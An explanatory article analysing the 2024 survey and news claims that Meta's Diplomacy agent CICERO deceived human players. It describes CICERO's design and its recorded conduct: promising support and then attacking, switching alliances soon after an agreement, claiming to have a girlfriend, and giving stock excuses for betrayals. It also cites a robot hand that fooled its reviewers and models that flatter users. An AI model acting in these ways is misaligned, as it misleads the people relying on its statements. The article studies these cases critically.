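# The "AI has learned to deceive" headlines about Meta's CICERO and other game-playing systems

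## What were the headlines about?

On 10 May 2024 the journal *Patterns* published a review article on deception by artificial intelligence, and news outlets reported that AI had learned to deceive people. AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024) ran the same day, and Business Insider's *AI has already figured out how to deceive humans* (2024) followed that weekend. The review's main example was CICERO, a system Meta had built to play the board game Diplomacy and had described as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to.

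Meta did not dispute the claim that CICERO had deceived other players. It told AFP that the system was "purely a research project" and that its researchers had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy. The reply is somewhat persuasive because the rules of Diplomacy allow players to promise one thing and do another, and most players expect this to happen to them eventually.

### How Diplomacy works

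Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each control a European great power in the years before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Meta describes the game as a cross between Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*.

The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet. Russia starts with four and every other power with three, which leaves twelve for the players to take in the opening turns. After that, a player can grow only by taking centres from another player. A player who reaches 18, just over half, wins outright. Otherwise the survivors agree to a draw, or the game stops at a set limit and the players count their centres.

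There are no dice, and every unit has the same strength. If two units try to enter the same province, neither gets in. To break the deadlock, a player needs support from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. That unit can belong to another player, which is why players form alliances. A power with three or four units will not get far alone, but two powers that support each other can overrun a third.

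Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the official rulebook, allows half an hour of negotiation before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Players can talk privately in pairs and say whatever they like, and nothing they say is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so a player learns whether an ally kept a promise only when it is too late to respond that turn. One of the rulebook's diagrams uses a lie to teach the movement rules. The Russian player has told Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, but orders it to stay. As a result, the German army ordered into Prussia cannot move, and neither can the German fleet behind it.

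Alliances break because only one player can win outright. Players call breaking an alliance a stab. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975) advised stabbing only when the attack will overwhelm the victim and prevent retaliation, and never for the sake of a single unit. But he also thought players were better off with alliances than without them, since the other side might keep its word. On this account, the agreements that last longest are those that enforce themselves. For example, Germany and Russia might agree to stay out of a strip of border provinces that contain no supply centres. Whoever breaks the agreement gains no supply centre on the first move, and the other side has time to respond.

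Lying also has drawbacks. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* tell beginners that lying in negotiation is part of the game, but warn that a player who lies all the time will run out of willing allies. So a player who cares only about winning still has good reason to keep most promises and to break one at the right moment. In Diplomacy, then, a long run of kept promises does not show that a player values honesty, and a single betrayal does not show that the player was plotting from the start.

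### What CICERO was

CICERO combined a language model with a planning program. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict how a text will continue, which also lets it write new text. Meta's researchers took a fairly small one, with 2.7 billion adjustable parameters, and trained it further on a dataset of almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played online. The planning program chose the moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them.

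Meta trained the planner with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In self-play, the system improves by playing against copies of itself. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why self-play was not enough for CICERO. In a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, the right kind of self-play eventually leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee does not hold in Diplomacy, where copies of a program can settle into habits that work well among themselves but make no sense to a human ally. An earlier Meta program trained by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even without any talking. The researchers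 therefore penalised CICERO's planner during self-play whenever it strayed too far from how people play.

Meta entered CICERO in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, where it played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An even split between seven players would give each about 14%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played five or more. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

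These are strong results, but news reports overstated them slightly. AFP placed CICERO in the top 10 percent of "experienced human players", but the figure covers only entrants in one league who played at least two games. The league was also fast, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped CICERO's odd messages pass without comment. The website had told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody told opponents that a player in their game was a machine until Meta's team disclosed it after the research ended.

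### What the survey did

The *Patterns* article is a survey, so most of its evidence comes from other people's experiments. It has five authors. Peter Park was a postdoctoral fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, was at Australian Catholic University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Aidan O'Gara, Michael Chen and Dan Hendrycks were all at the Center. The five did their own research on CICERO, going through records of its games and picking out exchanges in which, by their reading, it had broken its word or lied.

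In *AI deception* (2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some result other than the truth. The false beliefs must follow a pattern, so a one-off error does not count. The pattern must also occur because the system is geared towards something other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

Under this definition, a system can deceive without believing anything or wanting anyone to be misled. This differs from lying, in which a speaker says something they think is false so that the listener will believe it. The preprint of the survey, *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), counts as deception a case that few people would call lying, in which a language model repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. The model's training rewarded it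 for matching what people write, which includes this misconception, and readers come away with a false belief.

Park and colleagues chose the broad definition because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs or goals at all, and they did not want action on the risks to wait until philosophers settled the question. Their test is whether the behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. That is reasonable for a paper about risk, since a person who loses money because of a false statement is no better off if the machine had no intentions. But in ordinary English, calling someone deceptive implies that they meant to deceive, and people who read the word in a headline will not have the paper's definition in front of them. A later survey with a similar title, *AI Deception* (2025), uses a definition that adds a benefit to the system itself, describing systems that induce false beliefs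 "to secure self-beneficial outcomes".

The survey sorts its cases into special-use and general-purpose systems. Special-use systems do one job, and most of those in the survey were trained with reinforcement learning. They include CICERO, Pluribus, which plays poker, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. General-purpose systems are language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which people use for many tasks. In this group, Park and colleagues look at models that use deception as a strategy, and at models that flatter users, imitate human errors or give false accounts of their own reasoning. They concede that some readers will not regard the last three behaviors as deception.

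The order of events matters too, because the claim was older than the headlines and the best measurements came after them:

- **22 November 2022.** Meta's *CICERO* (2022) announces the system as an agent that "negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people". The research paper appears in the journal *Science*.
- **August 2023.** Park and colleagues post the preprint of their survey. An article for general readers, The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, makes the same case that year.
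- **10 May 2024.** *Patterns* publishes the final version, a press release goes out, and the news coverage begins.
- **June 2024.** Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, report an independent study of two dozen new games between CICERO and people, who marked the messages that they thought were lies.

When the headlines appeared, there were examples of CICERO deceiving people, but no figure for how often it did so. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how well CICERO could deceive or persuade. Without figures for both CICERO and human players, readers could not tell whether it was more deceptive than the people it played against.

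### Two questions in one headline

AFP opened its story with the long-standing warning about AI "going rogue" and added that, according to the new paper, this might already be happening. That opening mixes up two different questions.

One question is whether these systems produced false beliefs in people. This concerns behaviour, so an observer can largely answer it by comparing what CICERO told a player with the orders it then gave. The survey's definition suits this question well.

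The other question is whether the false beliefs show what the systems are aiming at. The phrase "going rogue" concerns this question. AI researchers call a system misaligned when an aim that guides its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users want, and the fear behind the headlines is that a machine will mislead people to further such an aim. Establishing that this has happened requires knowing what the training rewarded and how the system came to produce the message, as well as observing its behaviour.

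An example from the survey shows that the questions can have different answers. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and rewarded it when human reviewers approved of what they saw on camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping it. The reviewers were fooled, so the answer to the first question is yes. But Park and colleagues themselves say that the system had no explicit awareness of the reviewers and that its behavior resulted from how the training was set up, so it would be strange to conclude that the hand was trying to fool anyone.

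Several commentators at the time raised the question of whether the systems intended to deceive. Williams (2024), in *AI systems are getting better at tricking us*, covered the survey for MIT Technology Review under a subheading that described the apparent deception as AI "mindlessly achieving the goals we've set for it". Harin Sellahewa, a computing dean at the University of Buckingham, took the survey's concerns seriously in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*, but treated whether the systems had acted "intentionally" as a separate question. *AI deception?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, objected more bluntly to a news report that AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose". It complained that both the report and the research behind it attributed intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing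 the philosophical problems.

That last complaint is a little unfair to the survey, because its preprint has an appendix on this problem. Park and colleagues argue there that beliefs and goals may be the best available explanation of what some AI systems do. They give CICERO as an example, saying its goal was to win at Diplomacy by building up trust with other players. If CICERO did have that goal, it would not by itself make the system rogue, because Meta built CICERO to win at Diplomacy. But Meta said it also wanted CICERO to be honest, so whether a broken promise went against Meta's wishes depends on what sort of honesty Meta had tried to build in.

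## What did Meta mean when it called CICERO honest?

Meta's researchers made a fairly narrow claim about honesty in their paper and several looser ones outside it. The phrase "largely honest and helpful" comes from the discussion at the end of the *Science* paper. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote there that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, and that they had reached human-level play anyway by having the planner control what CICERO said. They also acknowledged that CICERO occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans". They did not mention keeping promises in that passage, and the paper gives no figure for how often CICERO kept them.

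Mike Lewis, one of the paper's authors, was more specific on Twitter. He wrote that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages "correspond to actions it currently plans to take", according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a December 2022 blog post. His next sentence began, "However, sometimes it changes its mind".

The team repeated this in a Reddit Q&A on 8 December 2022. Posting as MetaAI_Official, one member said that CICERO did not always follow through on what it had discussed, because it might change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, added that CICERO lied only by accident. He said it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

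Meta's publicity was less careful. A promotional video called CICERO "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative", and Meta's project page has a clip titled "Using honesty as a tactic". Some outlets went further. For example, The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* stated that CICERO does not renege on deals. Nobody at Meta seems to have claimed that, and Lewis's second sentence contradicts it.

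The preprint of Park and colleagues' survey, *AI Deception*, leaves out that second sentence, in which Lewis warned that CICERO might change its plans. It quotes the words "never intentionally backstab", interprets them as a claim that CICERO doesn't attack its allies, and tries to show that the claim is false. The omission makes Meta's position seem easier to refute than it was. But "intentionally" was a poor choice of word on Lewis's part. A stab in Diplomacy is an order to attack, and CICERO's planner selected every such order because it scored well. At most, the reassurance CICERO gave before the attack could have been unintentionally misleading.

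Goff also told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that CICERO performed better when it did not lie, even if it told a player outright that it was attacking them. CICERO had "learned on its own not to volunteer information", though it would usually answer a specific question honestly. Goff's idea of honesty therefore allowed CICERO to keep quiet about an attack.

Goff may well be right that lying is a poor strategy against people, but CICERO cannot have learned this from experience. Its self-play games contained no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computing power, so it never won or lost a training game because of a lie. The researchers themselves chose to abandon deception. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes one of them, Adam Lerer, who said they did so partly because CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term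 cost of lying".

The published experiments do not support Goff's claim either, although they are a weak test of it. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a copy of CICERO without the link between plans and messages or any of the message filters. Against six programs that imitated people, this copy scored 35.5%, slightly more than the complete system's 32.0%. Against six complete copies of CICERO, removing these parts made no real difference. The researchers warn that the imitation programs responded mainly to how many messages they received, whatever the messages said. Human players are harder to win over this way, but the paper and its supplement do not report the same comparison against people.

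### How the training messages got their labels

In CICERO's case, an intent is a set of planned moves for CICERO and the player it is writing to, not a state of mind. CICERO's language model received an intent, the board position, the recent moves and the conversation so far, and wrote a message to fit them. For example, if the intent had CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a request for that support.

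To train a model to do this, the researchers needed millions of human messages, each paired with the plan it expressed. The website's records contained the messages and the orders that players eventually gave, but the orders were an unreliable guide to what a message meant, because the player might have been lying or might have changed plans after writing it. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to read a conversation and predict the orders it implied, and used its predictions as labels.

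Conversations in which people lied would have skewed this labelling model, so the researchers tried to filter out the lies with a simple lie detector, which Brown and colleagues describe. For each turn in the data, they estimated how likely it was that somebody would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores and called the remainder the "truthful" subset. The method should work for lies that the victim would notice and resent, but it is less likely to catch lies that did no obvious harm. The 5% cut-off also does not measure how much people lied.

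The researchers used a different fix for changes of plan. They showed the labelling model each conversation only up to the message in question, then added two invented messages in which both players said they had entered the orders they had discussed. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predicted orders included the right ones 97% of the time, up from 77% for the simplest version of the model. Most of the improvement came from the invented agreements and from starting with a model that already knew Diplomacy conversation. Restricting the data to the truthful subset raised the figure from 93% to 97%.

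Park and colleagues say that Meta trained CICERO on the truthful subset, and cite this as one of Meta's efforts to make CICERO honest. This is only partly right, because Meta used the subset to train the labelling model. It trained the language model that wrote CICERO's messages on almost all of the 12.9 million messages in the dataset, including the lies.

The labels stopped the language model from copying the lies in its training data. Suppose a human player, as France, promised to support an English attack on Belgium and then ordered something else. The label would record the promised support, because the conversation pointed to that move. From many such pairs, the language model learned to associate a plan to give support with a promise to give it. During CICERO's own games, the researchers replaced the label with the orders CICERO was actually planning, and the same association led the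 model to write a message that matched the plan.

The link between CICERO's plans and its messages was probably least reliable when it planned to attack the player it was writing to, which is when that player most needed the truth. People who are about to attack someone seldom tell them, so very few messages in the training data were labeled with a plan to attack the recipient. The language model therefore had few examples of how to write a message based on such a plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

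### How a plan became a message

During each negotiation period, the planner used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player would do, and chose one set of orders for CICERO. These orders became CICERO's half of the intent for the current turn. The researchers had the planner settle on a single set so that CICERO's messages would not contradict its behaviour, although picking at random from several would have made its moves less predictable. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty", at the risk of telling a player which of their provinces CICERO was about to attack.

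The other half of the intent was a set of moves for the recipient. The program listed moves that the recipient was reasonably likely to make and that a person might plausibly suggest at that point in the conversation, then chose the one with the highest expected value for CICERO. The suggestion could well be good for the recipient too, since moves that benefited the recipient were more likely to be on the list. But "helpful" in Meta's phrase does not mean that CICERO put the other player's interests first.

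An intent also covered the turns up to the next round of movement. A model that imitated people, rather than the planner, chose the moves for those later turns, assuming the current turn went as intended. Brown and colleagues explain that this saved time, and that choosing the best moves for later turns mattered less because the future was so uncertain.

CICERO recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the orders in its latest plan. This is what Lewis meant by changing its mind. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing France, is at war with England and proposes that they call off the fight:

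- If England agrees, the planner puts an 85% probability on the English fleet withdrawing, and CICERO pulls its own fleet back.
- If England replies that it cannot trust France, the planner expects an attack, and CICERO sends its fleet against Edinburgh.
- If England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

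Nobody would call the peace offer in the second case a lie, since England turned it down. Sensible negotiators, even honest ones, revise their plans in response to what others say. CICERO's honesty depends on how good a reason it needed before dropping a plan it had already told someone about.

### How much an agreement counted

The planner's predictions came from an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player is trying to do well but also tends to behave as people usually do. For a given player, it looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

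U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

A policy, π, is a list of probabilities, one for each set of orders the player might give. The first term, u(π), is the player's expected score under that policy. τ is a second list of probabilities, produced by a model trained to imitate people, and it depends on the board and the conversation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. It is zero when π and τ are identical and grows as π puts more weight on moves that people would be unlikely to make. The number λ sets how much this distance matters, so the predicted player does what people normally do after such a conversation when λ is large, and whatever scores best when λ is small.

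CICERO used a related rule to choose its own orders. For each candidate set of orders a, it computed

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

and played the candidate with the highest total. Here u(a) is the final score that CICERO could expect if it gave those orders and the other players did what the planner predicted. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average is one seventh, or about 0.143. The logarithm is the natural one.

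CICERO's earlier messages could also affect the first term, by changing the planner's predictions of other players' moves. But only the second term rewarded CICERO for acting in line with the conversation, and its effect could be small. Suppose CICERO, playing France, has agreed to support England's move into Belgium. Given the conversation, the imitation model assigns a probability of 50% to the promised support and 0.5% to an attack on England. Because the attack is 100 times less likely, the second term lowers its value relative to the support by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. If the planner predicts that attacking will raise France's final score by more than that, say from 0.20 to 0.22, CICERO will attack.

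The penalty depends on a logarithm, so it grows slowly as the attack becomes less likely. If the attack were 1,000 times less likely than the promised support, the penalty would be about 0.021, just enough to make CICERO give the support in this example. If it were a million times less likely, the penalty would be only 0.041, so CICERO would still attack for a gain of 0.05.

These numbers are small compared with the value of a single supply centre. The league scored each player in proportion to the square of the number of centres they held at the end. If the five surviving players finished with 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the leader's share would be 100 out of 250, or 40%. Taking one more centre from the player in second place would raise that share to 121 out of 256, or about 47%. The gain of about 0.07 is five times the loss from the betrayal in the example, so even a one-in-five chance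 of it would be enough to tip the decision, provided that the attack carried no other risk.

Brown and colleagues similarly say that although λ is small, it made CICERO prefer actions consistent with the dialogue "if multiple actions had similar predicted values". So in practice, CICERO's agreements worked as a tie-breaker.

The term also represented agreements rather indirectly. The imitation model estimated what people would do after a given conversation and kept no list of promises. The people in its training data often broke their word, so in a position where many human players would have stabbed their ally, τ would give the stab a fairly high probability and the penalty would be smaller.

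The expected score did not make up for this. The model that estimated it used the board and the recent moves as input, but not the messages. Two attacks that led to the same position therefore received the same value, even if one broke a promise and the other followed weeks of open hostility. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not account for how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. Its calculation left out the risk of running out of willing allies, which gives human players a reason to keep most of their promises.

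Two other features may have held CICERO back somewhat. The planner considered only 35 sets of orders for each player, chosen from about 60 candidates by how likely they were under τ. A betrayal that people would almost never commit might therefore be left out, however profitable it was. The researchers also multiplied the λ values by ten on the first turn of the game, to give CICERO's opening moves the variety of human ones. If the increase applied to the final choice of orders, as their explanation suggests, the penalty for the attack in the example would have been 0.14 on that turn, about as much as an average player's entire score.

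CICERO's planner also modeled other players as sticking to their agreements more closely than CICERO did. When predicting their moves, it drew λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, most of them well above the 0.003 used for CICERO's own moves, and adjusted these for how volatile the position was. If a move would improve a player's expected score by 0.05, a λ of 0.3 makes that move only about 1.2 times as likely as it would otherwise be, while a λ of 0.003 makes it about 17 million times as likely. Bakhtin and colleagues chose different values so that the dialogue would inform CICERO's predictions of others while leaving CICERO itself "more leeway to deviate" when the typical human move was a bad one.

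The researchers had a good reason for this apparent double standard. A program that just does what people would do after a conversation is very easy to manipulate. Brown and colleagues tested the imitation model in a position where England's natural move was to ship an army to Norway, and the model gave that move about a 94% probability. They then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had made no such agreement, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability. In the human games, players had thanked each other only for agreements they had made, so the model treated the thanks as proof of an agreement.

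CICERO's planner was meant to overrule the imitation model in cases like this, but the rule for choosing orders could not distinguish an invented agreement from a real one. Both made certain moves more probable under the imitation model, τ, and a small gain in expected score could outweigh that effect in either case.

### How well the messages matched the plan

Conditioning the messages on intents made them more consistent with CICERO's plans. Two expert players who co-wrote the paper rated messages for 126 game situations without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 92.9% of the messages from CICERO's language model to be consistent with its plan for the next moves, compared with 83.3% for a version given the board but no intent and 76.2% for a plain language model given only the conversation. Together, the intents and the board information cut inconsistent messages from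 30 to 9.

These figures come from before any filtering, so they probably understate the consistency of the messages CICERO sent. The experts also picked the situations because they were interesting, which may have made them harder than usual. But 76.2% is high for a model with no access to the plan. Presumably a lot of Diplomacy conversation is vague enough to fit almost any set of orders, and a message can be consistent with a plan without revealing it.

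The experts compared each message with the plan CICERO had when it wrote it, not with the orders it later gave. If CICERO promised support, then attacked after receiving a message from another player, the promise would still have passed. The 92.9% therefore measures sincerity at the time of writing, not the share of promises CICERO kept.

CICERO's messages then went through several filters. The largest, a set of 16 classifiers for detecting nonsense, rejected about half of what the language model produced in the league games. Two other filters are more relevant to honesty.

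One of CICERO's message filters checked for messages that contradicted its plan. It used a model that predicted orders from conversation, and compared the probability of CICERO's planned orders with and without the new message. If the message noticeably lowered that probability, the program discarded it. A flat denial of a planned attack should fail this test, because anyone who believed the denial would no longer expect the attack.

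Brown and colleagues tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from five games between people and an early version of CICERO. Experts had found that 20 of them contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of those 20 (65%) and also threw out 24% of the acceptable messages. With only 20 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, and the 65% figure may be too high because the researchers chose the filter's threshold using the same messages. Still, some contradictions would clearly get through.

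The other filter removed messages that were bad for CICERO. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce that they are about to play rock. The program estimated how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and how well CICERO's planned orders would then do. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, it dropped the bottom three and picked at random from the remaining five. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would drop messages about 15% of the time. The filter seems to have improved the messages a little. When experts had a preference between a message that passed the filter and one that failed it, they chose the passing message 62% of the time.

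Even with both filters, CICERO could leave a player unprepared for an attack without saying anything false. Suppose CICERO is about to attack Italy. The first filter should remove the message "I won't attack you" because it makes the planned attack look less likely. The second may well remove "I'm about to attack you" because it lets Italy prepare a defence. A friendly remark about Turkey gets past both filters and gives Italy no warning.

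This fits Goff's description of a system that did not volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. His claim that CICERO had learned this "on its own" is harder to accept, because its training messages came from people who kept their attacks quiet, and the researchers had built a filter to do the same. Staying silent is not lying, but it could still count as deception in the survey's sense if it regularly leaves people with false beliefs.

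### Where the constraint stopped

Park and colleagues say that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then to uphold it. Meta's design addressed the first requirement for moves in the current turn. It did very little about the second, because not much besides the small term with λ held CICERO to an earlier agreement.

For later turns, CICERO did not really meet the first part either. If it told Russia it would stay out of Galicia next year, the planner had not worked out any orders for that year, and the message reflected a guess about what people in that position tend to do. The filter for contradictions checked only the current turn. The statement that all CICERO's messages corresponded to actions it currently planned to take did not usefully apply to such a promise, because there was no plan to compare it with. This is a considerable gap, because alliances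 in Diplomacy depend heavily on promises about future turns.

The intents also covered only CICERO and the player it was writing to. They contained nothing about what a third player had said or was planning, so they could not keep a remark to England about Germany's intentions accurate. They also left out CICERO's reasons for its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations among the things intents could not properly control, and say in their supplement that the language model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind complicated orders. Its explanations may have been the sort of thing people say in such situations, unconnected to how the planner had chosen the move.

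Conversation unrelated to the game was even less constrained. The language model had learned from people who chatted about their lives and internet connections, and it made up similar details about itself. In response, the researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game". That would stop some inventions, but it gave CICERO no way to tell the truth about itself. The researchers wanted it to pass for a human player anyway.

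A further problem arose when CICERO's plans changed. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later blog post critical of Meta, compares two people who back out of sharing a flat. One gets a job in another town and tells the prospective housemate at once, while the other says nothing for weeks. Most people would think much worse of the second. On this view, whether a change of plan is deceptive depends partly on whether you warn the person relying on you.

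CICERO had no mechanism for giving such a warning. A separate model decided when to send messages and to whom. Brown and colleagues report that this model received the conversation and the board as input, but not CICERO's intents. They added a rule that prompted CICERO to message a player when its initial plan for the turn involved cooperating with them, for example by supporting one of their units. They describe no equivalent rule for when CICERO dropped a plan it had already shared. The other player might learn of the change if the conversation continued and the new plan came up. Otherwise they would find out when everyone revealed their orders.

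In the league games, a message might not match even CICERO's current plan. To keep up with five-minute turns, the researchers gave each conversation its own machine, and a message took 10 to 30 seconds to produce. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the machine that was writing to England, so for a short time CICERO could send England a message based on a plan that its conversation with Germany had just overturned. The researchers mention that messages could be "slightly stale" in this way. It was a reasonable compromise for a fast game.

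*We need to talk about Cicero* concludes that CICERO's messages matched its plans too briefly to really count as consistency. It also suggests that Meta's team knew this and preferred not to say so plainly. The first point seems largely right. The second is speculation, and the public record is somewhat against it. Lewis and the team on Reddit both volunteered that CICERO changed its plans, and Meta's own paper discusses CICERO's failure to think about long-term relationships.

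The writer Gwern gave a better diagnosis in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*: "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property". Gwern speculated that CICERO might have learned to favour statements that later led to advantageous betrayals. In its simplest form this is unlikely, because CICERO learned the value of positions from games without messages. But it could still have learned to place a high value on a position next to a trusting, poorly defended neighbour, since players who reached one would often do well. CICERO could sincerely propose a friendly arrangement that put it in such a position, then attack on the next turn because an attack now scored best. The neighbour would have been misled even though each message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent.

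## What did the survey find in CICERO's game records?

Park and colleagues published four exchanges from CICERO's games. In three of them, CICERO turned on a player it had an agreement with, and in the fourth it claimed to have a girlfriend. The preprint of *AI Deception* labels these cases premeditated deception, betrayal and bald-faced lies. Meta's paper did not mention any of them, although Emily Dinan, who co-wrote it, had posted the girlfriend message online in 2022.

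Meta explained the broken promises by saying that CICERO sometimes changed its mind. That fits two of the cases fairly well. It is a strained explanation for the North Sea plot, the survey's best example, and it doesn't apply to CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend.

### The North Sea plot

In game 438141, CICERO played France, and people played England and Germany. The North Sea touches England's east coast and also Belgium, so an English player who gives it up is taking a risk. The version of *AI Deception* in *Patterns* gives this order of events:

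1. CICERO and Germany agreed to a "Sealion" alliance against England, named after the German plan to invade Britain in 1940, and decided to invade the North Sea.
2. CICERO told England that it would cooperate, and that it would support an English move out of the North Sea and into Belgium.
3. Once England seemed convinced, CICERO reported back to Germany.
4. At the end of the turn, CICERO attacked England in Belgium instead of giving the promised support.

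Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because CICERO approached England only "after planning with Germany to betray England". Nobody would say that a person who did the same had changed their mind.

But CICERO computed a new plan every time it sent or received a message, rather than holding on to one as a person does. Bakhtin and colleagues report an average of 292 messages per game. A league game had at most 16 turns with negotiation, so CICERO made about 18 new plans in each five-minute turn, or one roughly every 16 seconds. It could therefore have been planning to attack when it wrote to Germany, to give support when it wrote to England, and to attack again by the time orders were due, with each message matching its plan at the time.

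This is possible, but it requires two reversals, in the order that suited the ambush. A simpler explanation is that CICERO planned to attack throughout. CICERO suggested whichever plausible moves for England best suited its own orders. If those orders were hostile, we would expect it to suggest that England's fleet leave the North Sea.

The filter that removed strategically poor messages could have helped too. Bakhtin and colleagues write in their supplement that it rated messages assuming the recipient "does not know the agent's intended action". A message could therefore get a good rating because it worked on a player who didn't know what CICERO planned to do. They acknowledge that controlling messages this way has a potential for manipulation, which they describe as limited to plans in a board game.

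Under this explanation, the promise of support contradicted CICERO's plan at the time. The filter for contradictions should have caught it, but the filter missed some. Meta's own test suggests that slightly under 1% of the messages that got through would be contradictions, or about 50 of the 5,277 messages CICERO sent in the league. This is a crude estimate from a small sample, but it means a false promise to England would not be surprising.

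"Premeditated" still suggests a scheme that CICERO held throughout the conversation, and its planner had nowhere to store one. The closest thing was the message history. CICERO's language model had access to its messages with all six other players, so its input included the promise to England when it wrote to Germany. This probably explains why it told Germany that England thought CICERO was supporting him. That remark would be damning from a human player, but the planned moves passed to the language model covered only France and Germany, so the comment about England's beliefs must have come from what the model had learned about how people write to a fellow conspirator.

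The messages and final orders are consistent with either two changes of mind or one false promise. CICERO's internal plans at the time of each message would settle which explanation is right. Meta's team had watched such plans, and Andrew Goff wrote from the team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them". But he was speaking generally, eight months before the preprint singled out this game.

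England had little reason to care about the difference. It needed French support at the end of the turn, minutes later, and CICERO might drop the plan after Germany's next message without telling anyone. When people say "I'll support you", they normally mean that they will still do it after hearing from somebody else. England would have taken CICERO's words that way, but very little in CICERO's design made them true in that sense. So even if every message was sincere when CICERO sent it, the survey is right to count the exchange as deceptive under its definition, provided it was part of a pattern.

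### The demilitarised zone

The second case comes from the same game. Playing France, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone that both would keep their units out of. It then "quickly proposed" to Germany that they attack England instead. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal and say CICERO systematically betrayed its allies once an alliance "no longer served its goal of winning the game".

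A change of plan is a good explanation here. CICERO made the agreement before it formed the hostile plan, as would happen if a person meant the agreement and then saw a better option. CICERO's design also makes such changes likely, because its planner used agreements for little more than breaking ties between moves of similar value.

The agreement was also weaker than it sounded to England. A demilitarised zone is of little use if it lasts only one turn, so agreeing to one is mostly a promise about later turns, and CICERO's planner had not worked out any orders for those turns.

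Such offers are also routine in Diplomacy conversation, and Meta's researchers encouraged CICERO to write in this style. Because its opening messages varied a lot in quality, the researchers added sample messages by Diplomacy experts to the history that its language model saw. In one of the two samples that Bakhtin and colleagues print, Austria tells Germany that it is happy to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia demilitarised. In a blind test, participants preferred the messages written with such prompts in 73% of comparisons. The planned moves were supposed to control the substance of a message while the samples influenced only its style. But the planned moves could provide little of the substance of an offer to stay out of a province indefinitely.

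It was still disloyal by any normal standard for CICERO to propose attacking a player it had just made peace with, whatever the reason. But Park and colleagues describe only the proposal to Germany, not the orders that followed. In their account, CICERO switched sides in conversation, which is slightly less than breaking a commitment.

### The attack on Russia

In the third case, CICERO played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia, but attacked Russia anyway. The human player asked why, adding that Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

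The survey presents this as CICERO explaining its deception, and it does read like a confession, but it is also the standard excuse Diplomacy players give after betraying a neighbour. CICERO's language model received the moves the planner had chosen but not the reasons for them, so it could not report the real reason. One of the filters for nonsense checked justifications, but it was trained to distinguish human explanations from bad machine-written ones, so an explanation could pass if it sounded like something a person would say.

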